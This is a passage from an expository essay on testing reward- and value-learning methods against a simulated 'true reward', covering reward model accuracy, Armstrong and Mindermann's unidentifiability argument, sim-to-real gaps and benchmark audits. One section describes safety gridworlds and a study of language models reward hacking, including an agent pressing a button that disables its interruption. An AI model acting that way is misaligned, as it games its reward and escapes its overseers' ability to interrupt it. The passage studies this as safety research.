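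*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, but training also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose a reward gives 1 for tea, 0.99 for coffee and 0 for an empty cup. The order is right, but a robot that never serves empty cups gets almost no signal about which drink to choose. Razin and colleagues prove that training slows down when a reward varies little across the answers a model is likely to give.

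In their experiments, they used another reward model as R*. They also made a perfectly accurate copy of it that gave likely answers nearly equal scores. Training on this copy raised the true reward more slowly than training on models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the language model's own answers correctly. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of these less accurate models worked better than R*. With longer training, the gains from inaccurate rewards levelled off sooner, and the true reward sometimes fell. The best reward model also differed from one language model to another, so a retraining score applies to a particular pairing of reward and learner.

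*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) still found a gap between how reward models ranked on three tests of personal preferences and how they ranked after reinforcement learning. The rank correlations were 0.03 and 0.14 for two existing tests and 0.37 for the paper's new test.

### When good behaviour is enough

A café owner can reasonably ignore what reward a robot has learned if the robot serves the right drinks and the owner will use that same robot under the conditions in which it was tested, without training it further. McKinney and colleagues accept that the learned reward can then be thrown away, but they argue that such a method has learned a policy and shouldn't be described as learning a reward.

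The reward itself must be right if someone will use it to train another agent, such as a new robot or one with a better algorithm. It also matters if the robot keeps learning at work or if conditions change. Gleave and colleagues give an abstract example that fits the café. A customer prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, but the robot has learned to rank water above coffee. It correctly serves tea, but when the tea runs out, it serves water instead of coffee. In ambitious value learning, the learned function is supposed to describe what people care about, so good behaviour in one café would not be enough.

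An owner without R* can't calculate a true return or a learned reward's distance from R*. Watching the original robot would not have revealed the faults in the AIRL rewards, and testing predictions would not have revealed those in the feeding reward. Retraining is more useful because people can judge the result by eye. For example, they can see that a spoon has gone behind someone's head. Inspecting the learned reward may reveal other faults.

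Retraining in the same corridor would still not reveal the mistake about the coin. The tester would have to move the coin, which is an obvious thing to try if they know that R* rewards getting it. But a tester working with a real person's values has to guess which things only happen to go together in the test.

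## Whether people have a true reward to be measured against

An experimenter who measures a learned reward's distance from R* assumes that the simulated person wants something definite, which is safe because the experimenter wrote down what the person wants. For example, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a firefighting task with one true reward for professionalism and another for proximity, and its graphs plot the learned rewards against these originals. Nobody could draw such a graph for a real firefighter, because there would be no original numbers to plot.

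Experimenters sometimes give real people a true reward too, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did with the delivery task. But that was the experimenters' reward and not something the participants already cared about.

### A person with no labelled variable

The program that simulates the tea drinker has a line of code that sets the value of tea to 1, which a real tea drinker does not have.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes this kind of difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't part of the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same kinds of parts as everything else in it. Demski and Garrabrant observe that the best current theories of rational action describe agents like Alexei.

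Simulated people in value-learning experiments are like Alexei, basic objects with fixed inputs, fixed outputs and a reward stored inside, whereas real people are like Emmy. A customer ordering tea is a physical process involving habits, memories, thirst and a glance at the menu, and no part of that process is labeled "reward". The process can also change, as when Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. A machine built to satisfy people's preferences might give them the drug because their preferences would then be easier to satisfy. To score that machine, a tester would have to decide whether to use people's preferences from before or after the drug. In a simulation, the experimenter makes that decision by writing R*.

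None of this proves that people have no true reward. A fact about a person can exist without being labeled anywhere in the body, as blood type does. But biologists can say which physical facts make someone's blood type A, while there is no agreed account of which physical facts would determine someone's reward.

### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour can't settle whether people have a true reward.

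They start by splitting a person into a reward R and a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns any reward into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's skill, bias and carelessness. If π is the person's behaviour, then

p(R) = π.

For the simulated tea drinker, R is the value of the drinks and p is the choice formula, including b, which sets how reliably the drinker chooses the better drink.

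Armstrong and Mindermann then assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, which no real observer could. This includes what the person would say if asked about their preferences. Watching the person for longer would therefore tell the observer nothing new.

Even this observer can't work out R, because any reward can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces π. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward. Earlier ambiguities, such as whether every reward should be doubled, were milder because they didn't change which action was best.

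### Coffee lovers who always get it wrong

The tea drinker shows how bad the disagreement can be. The chance of ordering tea depends only on the product of b and d, where d is the value of tea minus the value of coffee. The experimenter set both to 1, which gives 73% tea. But b = −1 and d = −1 have the same product, so they also give 73%. A negative b describes someone who tends to choose the option they value less. On this second reading, the customer prefers coffee but usually orders tea.

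Offering more drinks wouldn't help, because reversing the signs of b and of every drink's value leaves the probability of every choice unchanged. Asking the customer wouldn't help either, because a person who reliably acts against their preferences might also misreport them.

The two readings require opposite behaviour from a robot. Over ten cups, a robot that serves only tea earns 10 under the first reading and 0 under the second. The experimenter calls the first reading correct only because the program sets b = 1.

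A robot that knew only that one of the readings was right could serve five teas and five coffees. It would lose 5 under either reading, which is half the worst possible loss, and no other plan guarantees a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show more generally that, whatever policy an agent follows, there is some reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward.

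In some situations, small children reliably choose the worse option. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a task in which a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats, and so get the tray with two, even though they understand the rule. A method that assumes that people choose sensibly would infer that these children prefer fewer treats.

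### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this preference would pick out the intended planner and reward. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output.

Any pair that fits the behaviour can be used to reproduce it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Armstrong and Mindermann found three pairs that come close to this minimum:

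- a reward of zero for everything, with a planner that produces the observed behaviour anyway;
- a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward;
- the negative of that reward, with a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

In the café example, the first pair describes a customer who wants nothing and orders out of habit, and the second describes one who never makes a mistake, because they want coffee on exactly the days they order it. Few people would accept either as an account of what the customer likes.

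These pairs are simple because they contain no information about which orders were mistakes. A believable account would need a lot of that information. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An account of those people's values would have to specify how strong the effect was and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

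Armstrong and Mindermann prove two parts of this argument. The three pairs are among the simplest, and reversing the signs of a planner and its reward barely changes their complexity. Both proofs assume a programming language that can express operations such as negation briefly. Someone could invent a language that gives the intended pair a one-character name, but that would amount to writing the answer into the language.

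They conjecture, but do not prove, that the intended pair is more complex than the other three. As support, they cite people's disagreements about what counts as rational and the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. The problem of the reversed signs would remain even if the conjecture were false. Rohin Shah, introducing a repost of an earlier essay by Armstrong on this subject, adds that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He regards it as suggestive, but not conclusive, about the methods machine-learning researchers use to favour simple models.

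### Looking inside the person

A tester who could see how someone reached a decision might do better than one who saw only the decision. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. Her call fits two rewards that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand.

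We might be able to tell which is right from Alice's decision procedure. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half. But a reader can tell the two versions apart only by trusting that a variable named "cards" stands for cards, and a brain has no variable names.

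Armstrong's essay *Learning human preferences* distinguishes between seeing a mechanism and knowing what its parts mean. Suppose someone removes all the names from the tea drinker's program and sets its two numbers to 2 and 0.5. A reader would see the program multiply them, but couldn't tell which measured the customer's reliability and which measured the difference between the drinks.

Understanding a machine completely can still leave open what it wants. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes a machine that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, then keeps pressing a second button until the outsider presses the switch again. The same program fits three interpretations. The machine might want to press the first button, and the switch overrides that wish. It might want to press the second, and the switch frees it to do so. Or the switch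 might change what it wants.

These cases would matter a great deal in people. Armstrong compares the switch to forced brain surgery, release from annoying social obligations, and a change in what gives someone pleasure. Anyone observing a real person would have other evidence about which had happened, but would need some idea of how to interpret it.

### Values as facts about the brain

Sotala argues that people do have something definite to be measured against. He starts from the distinction in reinforcement learning between reward, which an agent receives now, and value, the reward it can expect from a situation later. He suggests that human values are concepts that group situations in which people previously received rewards, and that the brain stores their value partly as pleasant or unpleasant feeling.

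This theory has advantages over inferring values from choices. It can describe a drug addict who wants the drug and also wants not to want it. It also includes the reasons behind preferences, which matter when the world changes. For example, American law once held that landowners owned the air above their land without limit. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. A record of landowners' earlier preferences would not have shown whether they had a good reason to object to aircraft.

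To score a learned reward against values as Sotala defines them, a tester would need a reliable way to measure those values in a brain, and would have to decide which brain processes count. Sotala notes that wanting something and liking it depend on different processes, and that one can change without the other. He concentrates on liking because it seems closer to what people care about, and he calls this a preliminary conjecture. The choice is sensible, but it is a judgement about what matters in a life, and brain measurements alone couldn't show that it was correct.

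*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) raises a related problem with inverse reinforcement learning. The method treats the function it infers as a person's reward, but that function is closer to the total value the person places on an outcome. Reward, in the psychological sense, is only one of the things that produced that value. So even if neuroscientists found a reward signal in the brain, it might be the wrong standard for judging the inferred function.

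### Values defined by the method that measures them

In *Learning values, or defining them?*, Armstrong compares two questions. One is whether a teapot is orbiting the Sun between Earth and Mars. Nobody has checked, but there either is one or isn't. The other is who won the 1986 World Cup football match between England and Argentina. Argentina won officially, but Diego Maradona scored one of its goals with his hand. Everyone knows what happened, so any remaining disagreement is about whether "won" means the official result or a win within the rules.

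Researchers usually treat human values like the teapot. They assume that a true reward exists and present their procedure as an imperfect way to find it. Armstrong thinks that most of them are really proposing a definition, as in the football case. He argues that researchers who believe in a true reward will respond to problems by trying to make the procedure converge on it, when they should ask whether the procedure is a good definition of human values.

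Suppose a café defines what customers want as whatever they order most often. By that definition, a customer who is trying to give up coffee but keeps ordering it wants coffee. Collecting more orders would make the result more precise but wouldn't improve the definition.

Armstrong holds that researchers should concentrate on the procedure even if a true reward exists, because nobody has defined that reward satisfactorily and it is hard to converge on something undefined. There is some reason to doubt this, since people built and improved thermometers for about two centuries before physicists had a satisfactory definition of temperature. They could do so partly because different instruments largely agreed. If very different ways of inferring values also agreed, that would be some evidence of a common target, although the agreement might only reflect assumptions about people that their designers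 shared.

If a procedure defines the values, it can't get them wrong, so there is nothing to score it against. A tester could still use it as a standard for less demanding methods. A café might define a customer's values as the result of a week of careful interviews, then test how closely a method matches that result from 100 orders. The score would measure how well the method approximated the interviews, but not whether the interviews were a good definition.

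### Values with no single right answer

Others doubt that people have one fixed set of values that researchers could discover or define. Someone may think it's fine to leave a party early, but not if the party is for their sister. However carefully they stated the rule, a new situation could call for another exception. On this view, an action can still be right or wrong in a given situation, even though no single reward function describes what a person values in every situation.

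*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a related criticism of representing values as numbers. Some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them against each other. If a customer can't say how much of a friend's company would make up for a bad cup of tea, an R* that assigns a number to each implies a rate of exchange that isn't part of the customer's values.

Psychologists have found that many answers people give about their preferences are less stable than a reward function requires. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews sixty years of this research. In a classic study of political opinion, the same people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same questions months apart. In other studies, people chose differently about a treatment depending on whether they heard that 90% of patients survived or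 that 10% died.

Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for inconsistency in two sets of human ratings used in research on language models. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The group's apparent values therefore depended heavily on which raters the researchers included.

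They allow that preferences can be real, and expect real ones to stay the same over time and under different wordings, to predict what people do, and to fit with related attitudes. Many judgements about clearly better and worse answers probably meet these criteria. But meeting them shows only that a person has something stable to measure. The simulated tea drinker's underlying tendency never changes, yet it is consistent with both a love of tea and a thwarted love of coffee.

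Some philosophers have proposed ways to make good decisions without one fixed set of values. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew combines the values of a person's past, present and future selves, giving more weight to selves more closely connected to the present one. Suppose a customer now values coffee at 4 and tea at 1, but next year will value coffee at 0 and tea at 2. With equal weight on both years, coffee scores 2 and tea 1.5. If next year counts twice as much as this year, coffee scores 1.33 and tea 1.67. A tester could score a robot against either result, but would first have to choose the weights. Pettigrew offers considerations for choosing them but no fixed rule.

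Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms, in *The Pursuit of Happiness* (2020), consider disagreements between people. If two customers want the last biscuit, there may be no fact about who wants it more, because each measures desire on a private scale. They may still settle on a convention about who gets it. A tester could check whether a method predicts such conventions, which are observable. But predicting an agreement doesn't establish what ought to happen, since two burglars can also agree on how to divide what they stole.

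### What people would want on reflection

Another possible standard is what a person would want if they knew more and had thought carefully. This standard allows for mistaken choices. A customer who orders coffee because they wrongly believe the tea has run out would have ordered tea if they had known it was available. Philosophers have developed several forms of this idea, including John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together.

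Using the result of a person's reflection as a standard for scoring requires an exact description of the reflection process, and the result shouldn't depend on accidents such as the order in which the person hears the arguments. Armstrong and Mindermann call the existing proposals underdefined and disputed. They cite one study in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument, and another in which the order of questions changed how people assessed their own values.

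Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* shows how much can depend on the details of combining preferences. A robot sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt into bins. Armstrong gives it contradictory preferences of different strengths, then combines them into a single function. The robot prefers some positions on the belt to others, but for blue eggs it has no preference between the belt and the floor. To compare the two groups, Armstrong sets their average values equal.

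Oddly, this default gives some positions on the belt a positive value, even though the robot dislikes any object moving further along the belt. Armstrong then adds a preference that only preferences involving bins should count, which removes all the belt values.

The two results differ because Armstrong changed which of the robot's attitudes could overrule others, not because the robot discovered anything about eggs. A researcher testing a method on this robot would get a different R* depending on which version of the process they used. For real people, a tester would have to show that reasonable versions of the process lead to similar results, at least on the choices included in the test.

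### People already read each other's preferences

An obvious objection is that people work out what others want every day. A friend who has seen someone order tea a few times will buy them tea and usually be right. If behaviour were compatible with any reward, this should be impossible.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their result applies to people too, so people must be using shared assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what it is reasonable to want and what counts as a mistake. For example, a friend assumes that someone who keeps ordering tea and smiles when drinking it likes tea, and isn't ordering it by mistake while wanting coffee.

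The friend's success is still important evidence that people have enough in common for one person's assumptions to work for another, at least with hot drinks. But it can't prove those assumptions, because someone who believed in the failed coffee lover would predict the same orders and smiles, and would interpret the smiles differently.

To turn this everyday skill into a scoring standard, researchers would have to write the assumptions down or use human judges who share them. They would also have to check that the judges agree about the test cases. Judges are likely to agree on whether someone enjoyed a cup of tea, but agreement is less certain on harder questions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

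### How much the assumptions narrow things down

A few assumptions can rule out many rewards. Assuming that b is positive is enough to reject the failed coffee lover, although it would give the wrong answer for three-year-olds choosing between trays of treats. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong suggests other assumptions, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that shouting and a red face indicate anger. He hopes a few of these might be enough to identify a person's preferences, but he also describes a pessimistic case in which preferences, beliefs and biases are too tangled to separate, even with many examples.

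A reader of that essay defended simplicity with the example of ice hockey. When the teams switch ends after the first period, a description of the players as trying to score in the opposing goal needs only one detail changed, so the idea of preferences makes the description shorter. This is a good reason to expect goals to be useful to a learning system. It doesn't solve the problem of signs, though, because a description in which both teams are trying to lose, and are consistently bad at it, would need only the same small change.

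Assuming a positive b isn't enough, as the customer who often takes the left-hand cup out of habit shows. That customer chooses tea 84% of the time when it is on the left and 44% when it is on the right. A customer with no such habit would do the same if they chose by the usual formula with b = 1, valued tea 0.70 above coffee, and valued the left-hand cup 0.95 above the right-hand one.

Both explanations assume that the customer tends to choose better options, but they disagree about what the robot should serve when the coffee is on the left. It should serve tea if taking the left-hand cup is just a habit, and coffee if the customer values the left-hand cup. Trying more pairs of drinks could rule out these particular numbers, because the two explanations would then predict different orders, but a more elaborate set of values could always be made to fit the new orders. To conclude that the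 choice is a habit, someone has to judge that people respond to position by habit and rarely care about it.

Most people would make that judgement easily. A tester could make it too, as long as they stated it before scoring the methods and checked whether other reasonable assumptions would change the ranking.

### An uncertain reward and a missing one

Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour and simplicity can't identify a person's true reward, but not that the person has none. A tester might therefore treat R* as an ordinary unknown and assign a probability to each possibility. If there is a 90% chance that the customer prefers tea and a 10% chance that they prefer coffee, a robot that serves ten teas has an expected return of 9.

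This is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, but the tester needs a basis for the 90%. New evidence could change the figure if the tester doesn't know whether the customer tasted both drinks. When the choice is between the tea lover and the failed coffee lover, no amount of behaviour could change it, because both readings predict every order equally well. The probabilities would stay as the tester first assumed them.

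If there is no true reward, the 90% isn't a probability of being right, but it might express how much weight the tester gives to one definition of the customer's values. The robot would still score 9 by the same arithmetic, but the score would mean something different. Two methods that disagree may then both be acceptable, and calling one more accurate would be a mistake, whereas at least one would be wrong if a true reward existed but was unknown.

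A tester can sometimes compare two robots without knowing whether the customer has a true reward. If one robot serves the customer better under every reward that reasonable people would accept, the ranking holds whichever reward is true, and even if none is. If the ranking depends on the reward, the tester has to defend their choice of reward. In a simulation, the experimenter makes that choice before the test begins, when writing R*.

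## What success and failure in simulation show about real people

A high score against R* shows that a method learned what a simulated person wants. Researchers hope that the method will also work for real people, but getting from the score to that conclusion takes an argument with five premises:

1. The method scored highly.
2. R* did not leak.
3. Real people resemble the simulated person in the ways that matter to the method.
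4. Something in real people plays the part of R*.
5. The tested situations cover those in which people will use the method.

If any of these is false, the score no longer supports the conclusion, though the method may still work.

### Evidence for the premises

The high score is the easiest premise to check. A researcher can repeat the experiment with different random seeds and compare the result with a control run. If the claim is about the learned reward, the researcher can also train a new agent on that reward.

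To show that R* did not leak, researchers have to account for every use of it, including in tuning, which can turn a mediocre score into an excellent one. It is easy to get this wrong. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, present EARS, a method that learns a reward from preferences between imagined outcomes, such as a strict lockdown with few critically ill patients and a looser one with more. They score EARS by how similarly the learned reward and R* rank 500 recorded runs, which they say they used only for evaluation. But R* can't score imagined outcomes directly, so they built a stand-in for it and, according to an appendix, fitted the stand-in to R*'s ranking of the same 500 runs. The simulated preferences therefore contained information about the test, which they could have avoided by fitting the stand-in to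 a separate set of runs.

The best way to find out whether people resemble the simulated person is to replace the simulated person with real people and change nothing else. Kharyal and colleagues did this with eight people and found only a small gap. Zhou, Sun and colleagues did it with 451 people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026). They used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and shop customers, who are normally played by a language model. They gave people the same 165 customer roles and kept the agent and the scoring rule unchanged.

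The agent succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. The simulated customers were more cooperative, tended to give all their details at once, and quietly changed approach after the agent made a mistake, where people would push back. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to human customers, the best of 31 language models scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably more realistic customers.

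In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated customers on the shop tasks from the same benchmark made the agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. The simulated customers were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a simulation may be good enough for some groups but not for others.

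Both studies tested customer service, not value learning. In the larger one, participants acted out goals that the researchers had given them. The simulated customers had the same goals, so the gap that study found comes from how people pursue a goal.

It is harder to find evidence that people have something corresponding to R*, because behaviour alone can't identify a person's reward. It would help if people's answers stayed the same when questions were reworded, or if very different methods of inferring their values agreed. τ-bench shows how a scoring rule can miss what people care about even when they have an assigned goal. The rule checks whether the company's database ends up in the expected state, so a correct refund after a maddening conversation counts as a success. Its scores were largely unrelated to how people rated the service.

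Researchers can support the premise about coverage by changing the test conditions, for example by letting the café run out of tea, but they can only test changes they think of.

### Why a failure usually tells more than a success

Simulated people are usually easier to learn from than real ones. They follow a fixed rule, never tire, and answer as many questions as the experimenter likes. A method that can't learn from them probably won't learn from real people, but one that succeeds may still depend on those advantages. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) make a similar argument about safety in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. They offer small grid worlds as minimal checks, because an algorithm that behaves unsafely there is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated real setting.

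Some invented figures show how large the difference can be. Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 methods would work for real people. If 95% of these pass the simulation, 285 pass and 15 fail. If 70% of the other 700 pass too, that adds 490 passes and 210 failures. The chance that a method works for people, which was 30% before the test, is now

after a pass: 285 / (285 + 490) = 37%

after a failure: 15 / (15 + 210) = 7%.

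With these figures, a method would have to pass ten independent simulations before its chance of working reached 90%. Simulations are rarely independent, because researchers tend to build the same assumptions into all of them. A method that is misled by customers who take the left-hand cup out of habit will pass all ten if no simulated customer has that habit.

Making the test more demanding helps more than repeating it. A single pass would raise the chance that a method works from 30% to 58% if only 30% of the methods that don't work could pass, but only to 31% if leakage let 90% of them pass.

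### When a failure misleads

The calculation assumes that methods that work for people will almost always pass. But an agent may fail to optimise a sound learned reward. If this meant that only 75% of working methods passed, a failure would lower the chance that a method works for people from 30% to just 26%. Researchers can check for this problem by training the same kind of agent on R*. If that agent also fails, the poor score is no evidence against the learned reward.

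A method may also fail because it never received the information it needed. In one of Leike and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent's route crosses a square that stops it half the time, and a detour takes it to a button that disables the interruption. The reward the agent sees favours pressing the button, but a hidden R* does not. Leike and colleagues expected standard reinforcement learning agents to do badly on tasks like this, because such agents had no way to detect a goal beyond the visible reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests language models in text versions of the same worlds, with prompts that leave out the objectives and safety rules. A model that presses the button there has not done what the designers wanted, but it might have learned what they wanted if it had been given suitable evidence.

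In one version of the EARS experiment, a language model labelled the preferences by following a written description of the goal. On one pandemic task, the reward learned from a realistic description tended to rank the runs in the opposite order to R* (a correlation of −0.43). A far more detailed description raised the correlation to 0.32. At least part of the failure therefore probably came from the description and not from the way EARS learns.

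Simulated people can also be harder to learn from than real ones, as Christiano and colleagues found with the Ant robot and Enduro. A researcher who gave up on a method after a poor result with simulated labels could be abandoning one that is useful with real people.

### What a known reward is good for

A researcher who knows R* can see exactly what a method got wrong. They can also change one line of code and repeat the experiment with the same simulated person, whereas a real participant would remember the first session. And they can cheaply test the method on thousands of simulated people with different habits.

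In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) used a set of tiny tasks, each designed to test one ability or expose one common fault. They compare the tasks to unit tests, which programmers use to check individual parts of a program. They ran each algorithm 15 times per task, with no tuning and mostly default settings, so they did not use R* to choose the settings. However, some poor scores may only reflect unsuitable defaults.

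| Task | The difficulty | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | A shortcut reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a reward of −100 | An early form of inverse reinforcement learning did poorly, and a later form that handles chance correctly did well |
| EarlyTerm | The agent should prolong the run in one version and end it in the other | Two implementations of GAIL always favoured long runs, and a third favoured short ones |
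| Branching | The agent must get ten two-way choices right before it earns anything | Preference learning did worse than methods with demonstrations |
| InitShift | The learner starts in a place that the demonstrator never visited | Methods with demonstrations failed, and preference learning succeeded |

The tasks are simple enough to show why a method failed. In Branching, an agent that chooses at random finds the goal once in 1,024 attempts, and a preference learner can't discover that the goal is good until it appears in a clip, so the method failed because it didn't explore enough, not because it inferred preferences incorrectly. In InitShift, the demonstrations don't show which of the learner's two options is better, so the learner needs a different kind of data, not a better way of copying the demonstrator.

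EarlyTerm also produced successes that were not evidence of learning. Every step in it gives the same reward, and the preference learner compared clips of equal length, so every comparison was a tie. The agent kept its random initial reward, which happened to produce expert behaviour in some runs.

Freire and colleagues then used the tasks to improve the preference learner. When the agent took a random action 10% of the time while collecting clips, it roughly matched or beat the original on every task. A bonus for visiting situations that were rare in the comparisons helped in Branching but hurt in two other tasks, perhaps because the agent explored too much. With human labellers, each variant would have needed new answers.

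In DERAIL, the demonstrations came from an optimal expert and the comparisons came from R* itself. The tests can therefore reveal faults in algorithms, but they can't show how those algorithms handle human habits.

### Parameter recovery in psychology

Psychologists who build mathematical models of behaviour also test their methods on data with known answers. A typical model is a formula for choices with unknown numbers, such as how quickly a person learns and how reliably they pick the better option. Before applying the model to people, researchers simulate choices using numbers they chose and check whether their fitting procedure recovers those numbers, a test they call parameter recovery.

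Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, consider parameter recovery crucial, since poor recovery usually means the code has a bug or the experiment has too little data. But they describe success as a "best-case scenario", because whatever produces human behaviour is probably much more complex than the model.

Recovery has limits even in the best case. In one example, a simulated person makes 1,000 choices between two slot machines that pay out 20% and 80% of the time. The procedure recovered the reliability number well when it was between 1 and 10, but less well outside that range. In another example, the simulated person favoured the left-hand machine. Fitting a model that ignored this preference made both the learning speed and the reliability number harder to recover.

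Wilson and Collins treat validation as a separate step that requires real behaviour. The researcher fits the model to people's choices, simulates choices with the fitted parameters, and checks whether the simulated choices resemble the real ones. Wilson and Collins describe a model that only repeats its earlier choices. It fitted one dataset better than a rival model did, but its choices did not depend on rewards, so it could not switch when the better option changed. Not everyone uses "validation" this way. The modelling toolbox *cpm*, for example, lists parameter recovery as a validation technique.

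They also show why a perfect record in simulation can mean little. They generated data from each of five models and recorded which model fitted best. The simplest model, which chooses at random with a fixed bias, always fitted its own data best. But it often fitted other models' data best too, so when it fitted best, there was only a 54% chance that it had produced the data. The most complex model fitted its own data best just 30% of the time, but when it fitted best, there was a 97% chance that it had produced the data.

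A value-learning experiment that compares a learned reward with the ground-truth reward R* is a kind of parameter recovery. Validating the model would require data from people, and even a model that reproduced their behaviour could be wrong about what they value.

### Auditing a paper from 2026

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, describes its experiments in enough detail to trace every role R* played. Their method first learns a reward function for each named value, such as comfort, and then learns how much weight a particular agent gives each value.

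The tests used two simulations. In Firefighters, an agent in a burning building balances professionalism against proximity, which here means saving lives whatever the consequences. In Roadworld, drivers choose routes through part of Shanghai's road network according to sustainability, comfort and efficiency.

R* produced all the data. To learn the reward for each value, the method compared 10,000 pairs of runs in Firefighters and 7,000 in Roadworld. The runs came from an agent that followed that value's true reward a fifth of the time and otherwise acted at random. Each label gave the exact Bradley–Terry probability that one run would be preferred to the other, calculated from their true returns. For the tea drinker, the label would be 0.731 instead of "tea", and that one number would be enough to work out that tea is worth exactly 1 more than coffee. No person could report a preference so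 precisely. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest using people's ratings to approximate these labels, but they did not test this here.

The second stage of the method is meant to learn an agent's weights from examples of its behaviour. In the experiments, however, they calculated how often the agent would take each action directly from its true policy. They say that a real application would have to estimate these frequencies from examples. If the finished system is meant to learn from people, both the exact labels and the exact frequencies are leakage.

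R* also shaped the method's inputs and the rewards it could produce. In Roadworld, the inputs for each stretch of road were its fuel, discomfort and time costs, and the true rewards were the negatives of these costs. To learn what comfort meant, the method only had to pick the right one of three inputs. In Firefighters, the method had to learn a more complicated rule, but its network could only produce rewards between −1 and 1, the same range as R*.

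It is unclear whether R* influenced the settings. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues chose a run length of 50 actions in Firefighters after initial experiments, but they don't explain how they chose the learning rates or network sizes.

R* then provided the scores. In Firefighters, the learned value rewards ranked about 99% of random pairs of runs in the same order as R*, and the learned weights were within 0.002 of the true ones. This agreement with R* doesn't show that the method learned what professionalism is. According to the paper's description, evacuating people is less professional when the firefighter knows little about the building. The published reward formula instead subtracts 0.1 when the firefighter knows the building well. If the code matches the formula, a method that learned R* perfectly would have learned this mistake.

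At most, the experiments show that the method can learn rewards that rank at least 95% of random pairs correctly and can almost exactly reproduce an agent's behaviour in the same environment. They support this claim only if the method receives exact preference strengths, inputs that contain whatever the values depend on, and the agent's exact action frequencies. The agent must also choose as the method assumes and combine its values as a weighted sum. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far the results extend to real data.

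In Roadworld, the method reproduced every simulated driver's routes but often got the weights wrong. This failure is more informative about real people than the method's other results.

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |

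The driver in the top row does not care about sustainability and always takes the faster of two equally comfortable routes. A driver with the learned weights would take the slower one whenever its fuel saving was more than about three times its time loss on the experiment's cost scales.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that fast roads in this network also tend to save fuel, so different weights can lead to the same routes. The method had exact frequencies and matched the drivers' behaviour with zero error, so neither noisy data nor poor optimisation can be the cause. More trips on the same roads wouldn't help. Real drivers' routes would be just as ambiguous wherever speed and fuel economy go together, so a researcher would need to observe drivers on roads where the two conflict, or ask them to choose between a faster road and a more economical one.

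## Testing without a reward function to check

Researchers can also keep R* out of an experiment by never writing a reward function. They describe a task in words and let people judge the results. The best-known test of this kind is BASALT, the Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks, which ran as a competition in 2021 and 2022. Its agents play Minecraft, a video game about exploring and building in a world made of blocks.

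### Four tasks and a panel of judges

Shah and colleagues set competitors four tasks:

- FindCave: find a natural cave.
- MakeWaterfall: create a waterfall in the mountains and take a scenic picture of it.
- CreateVillageAnimalPen: build a pen next to a village house and get a pair of farm animals into it.
- BuildVillageHouse: build a house in the style of the village without damaging anything.

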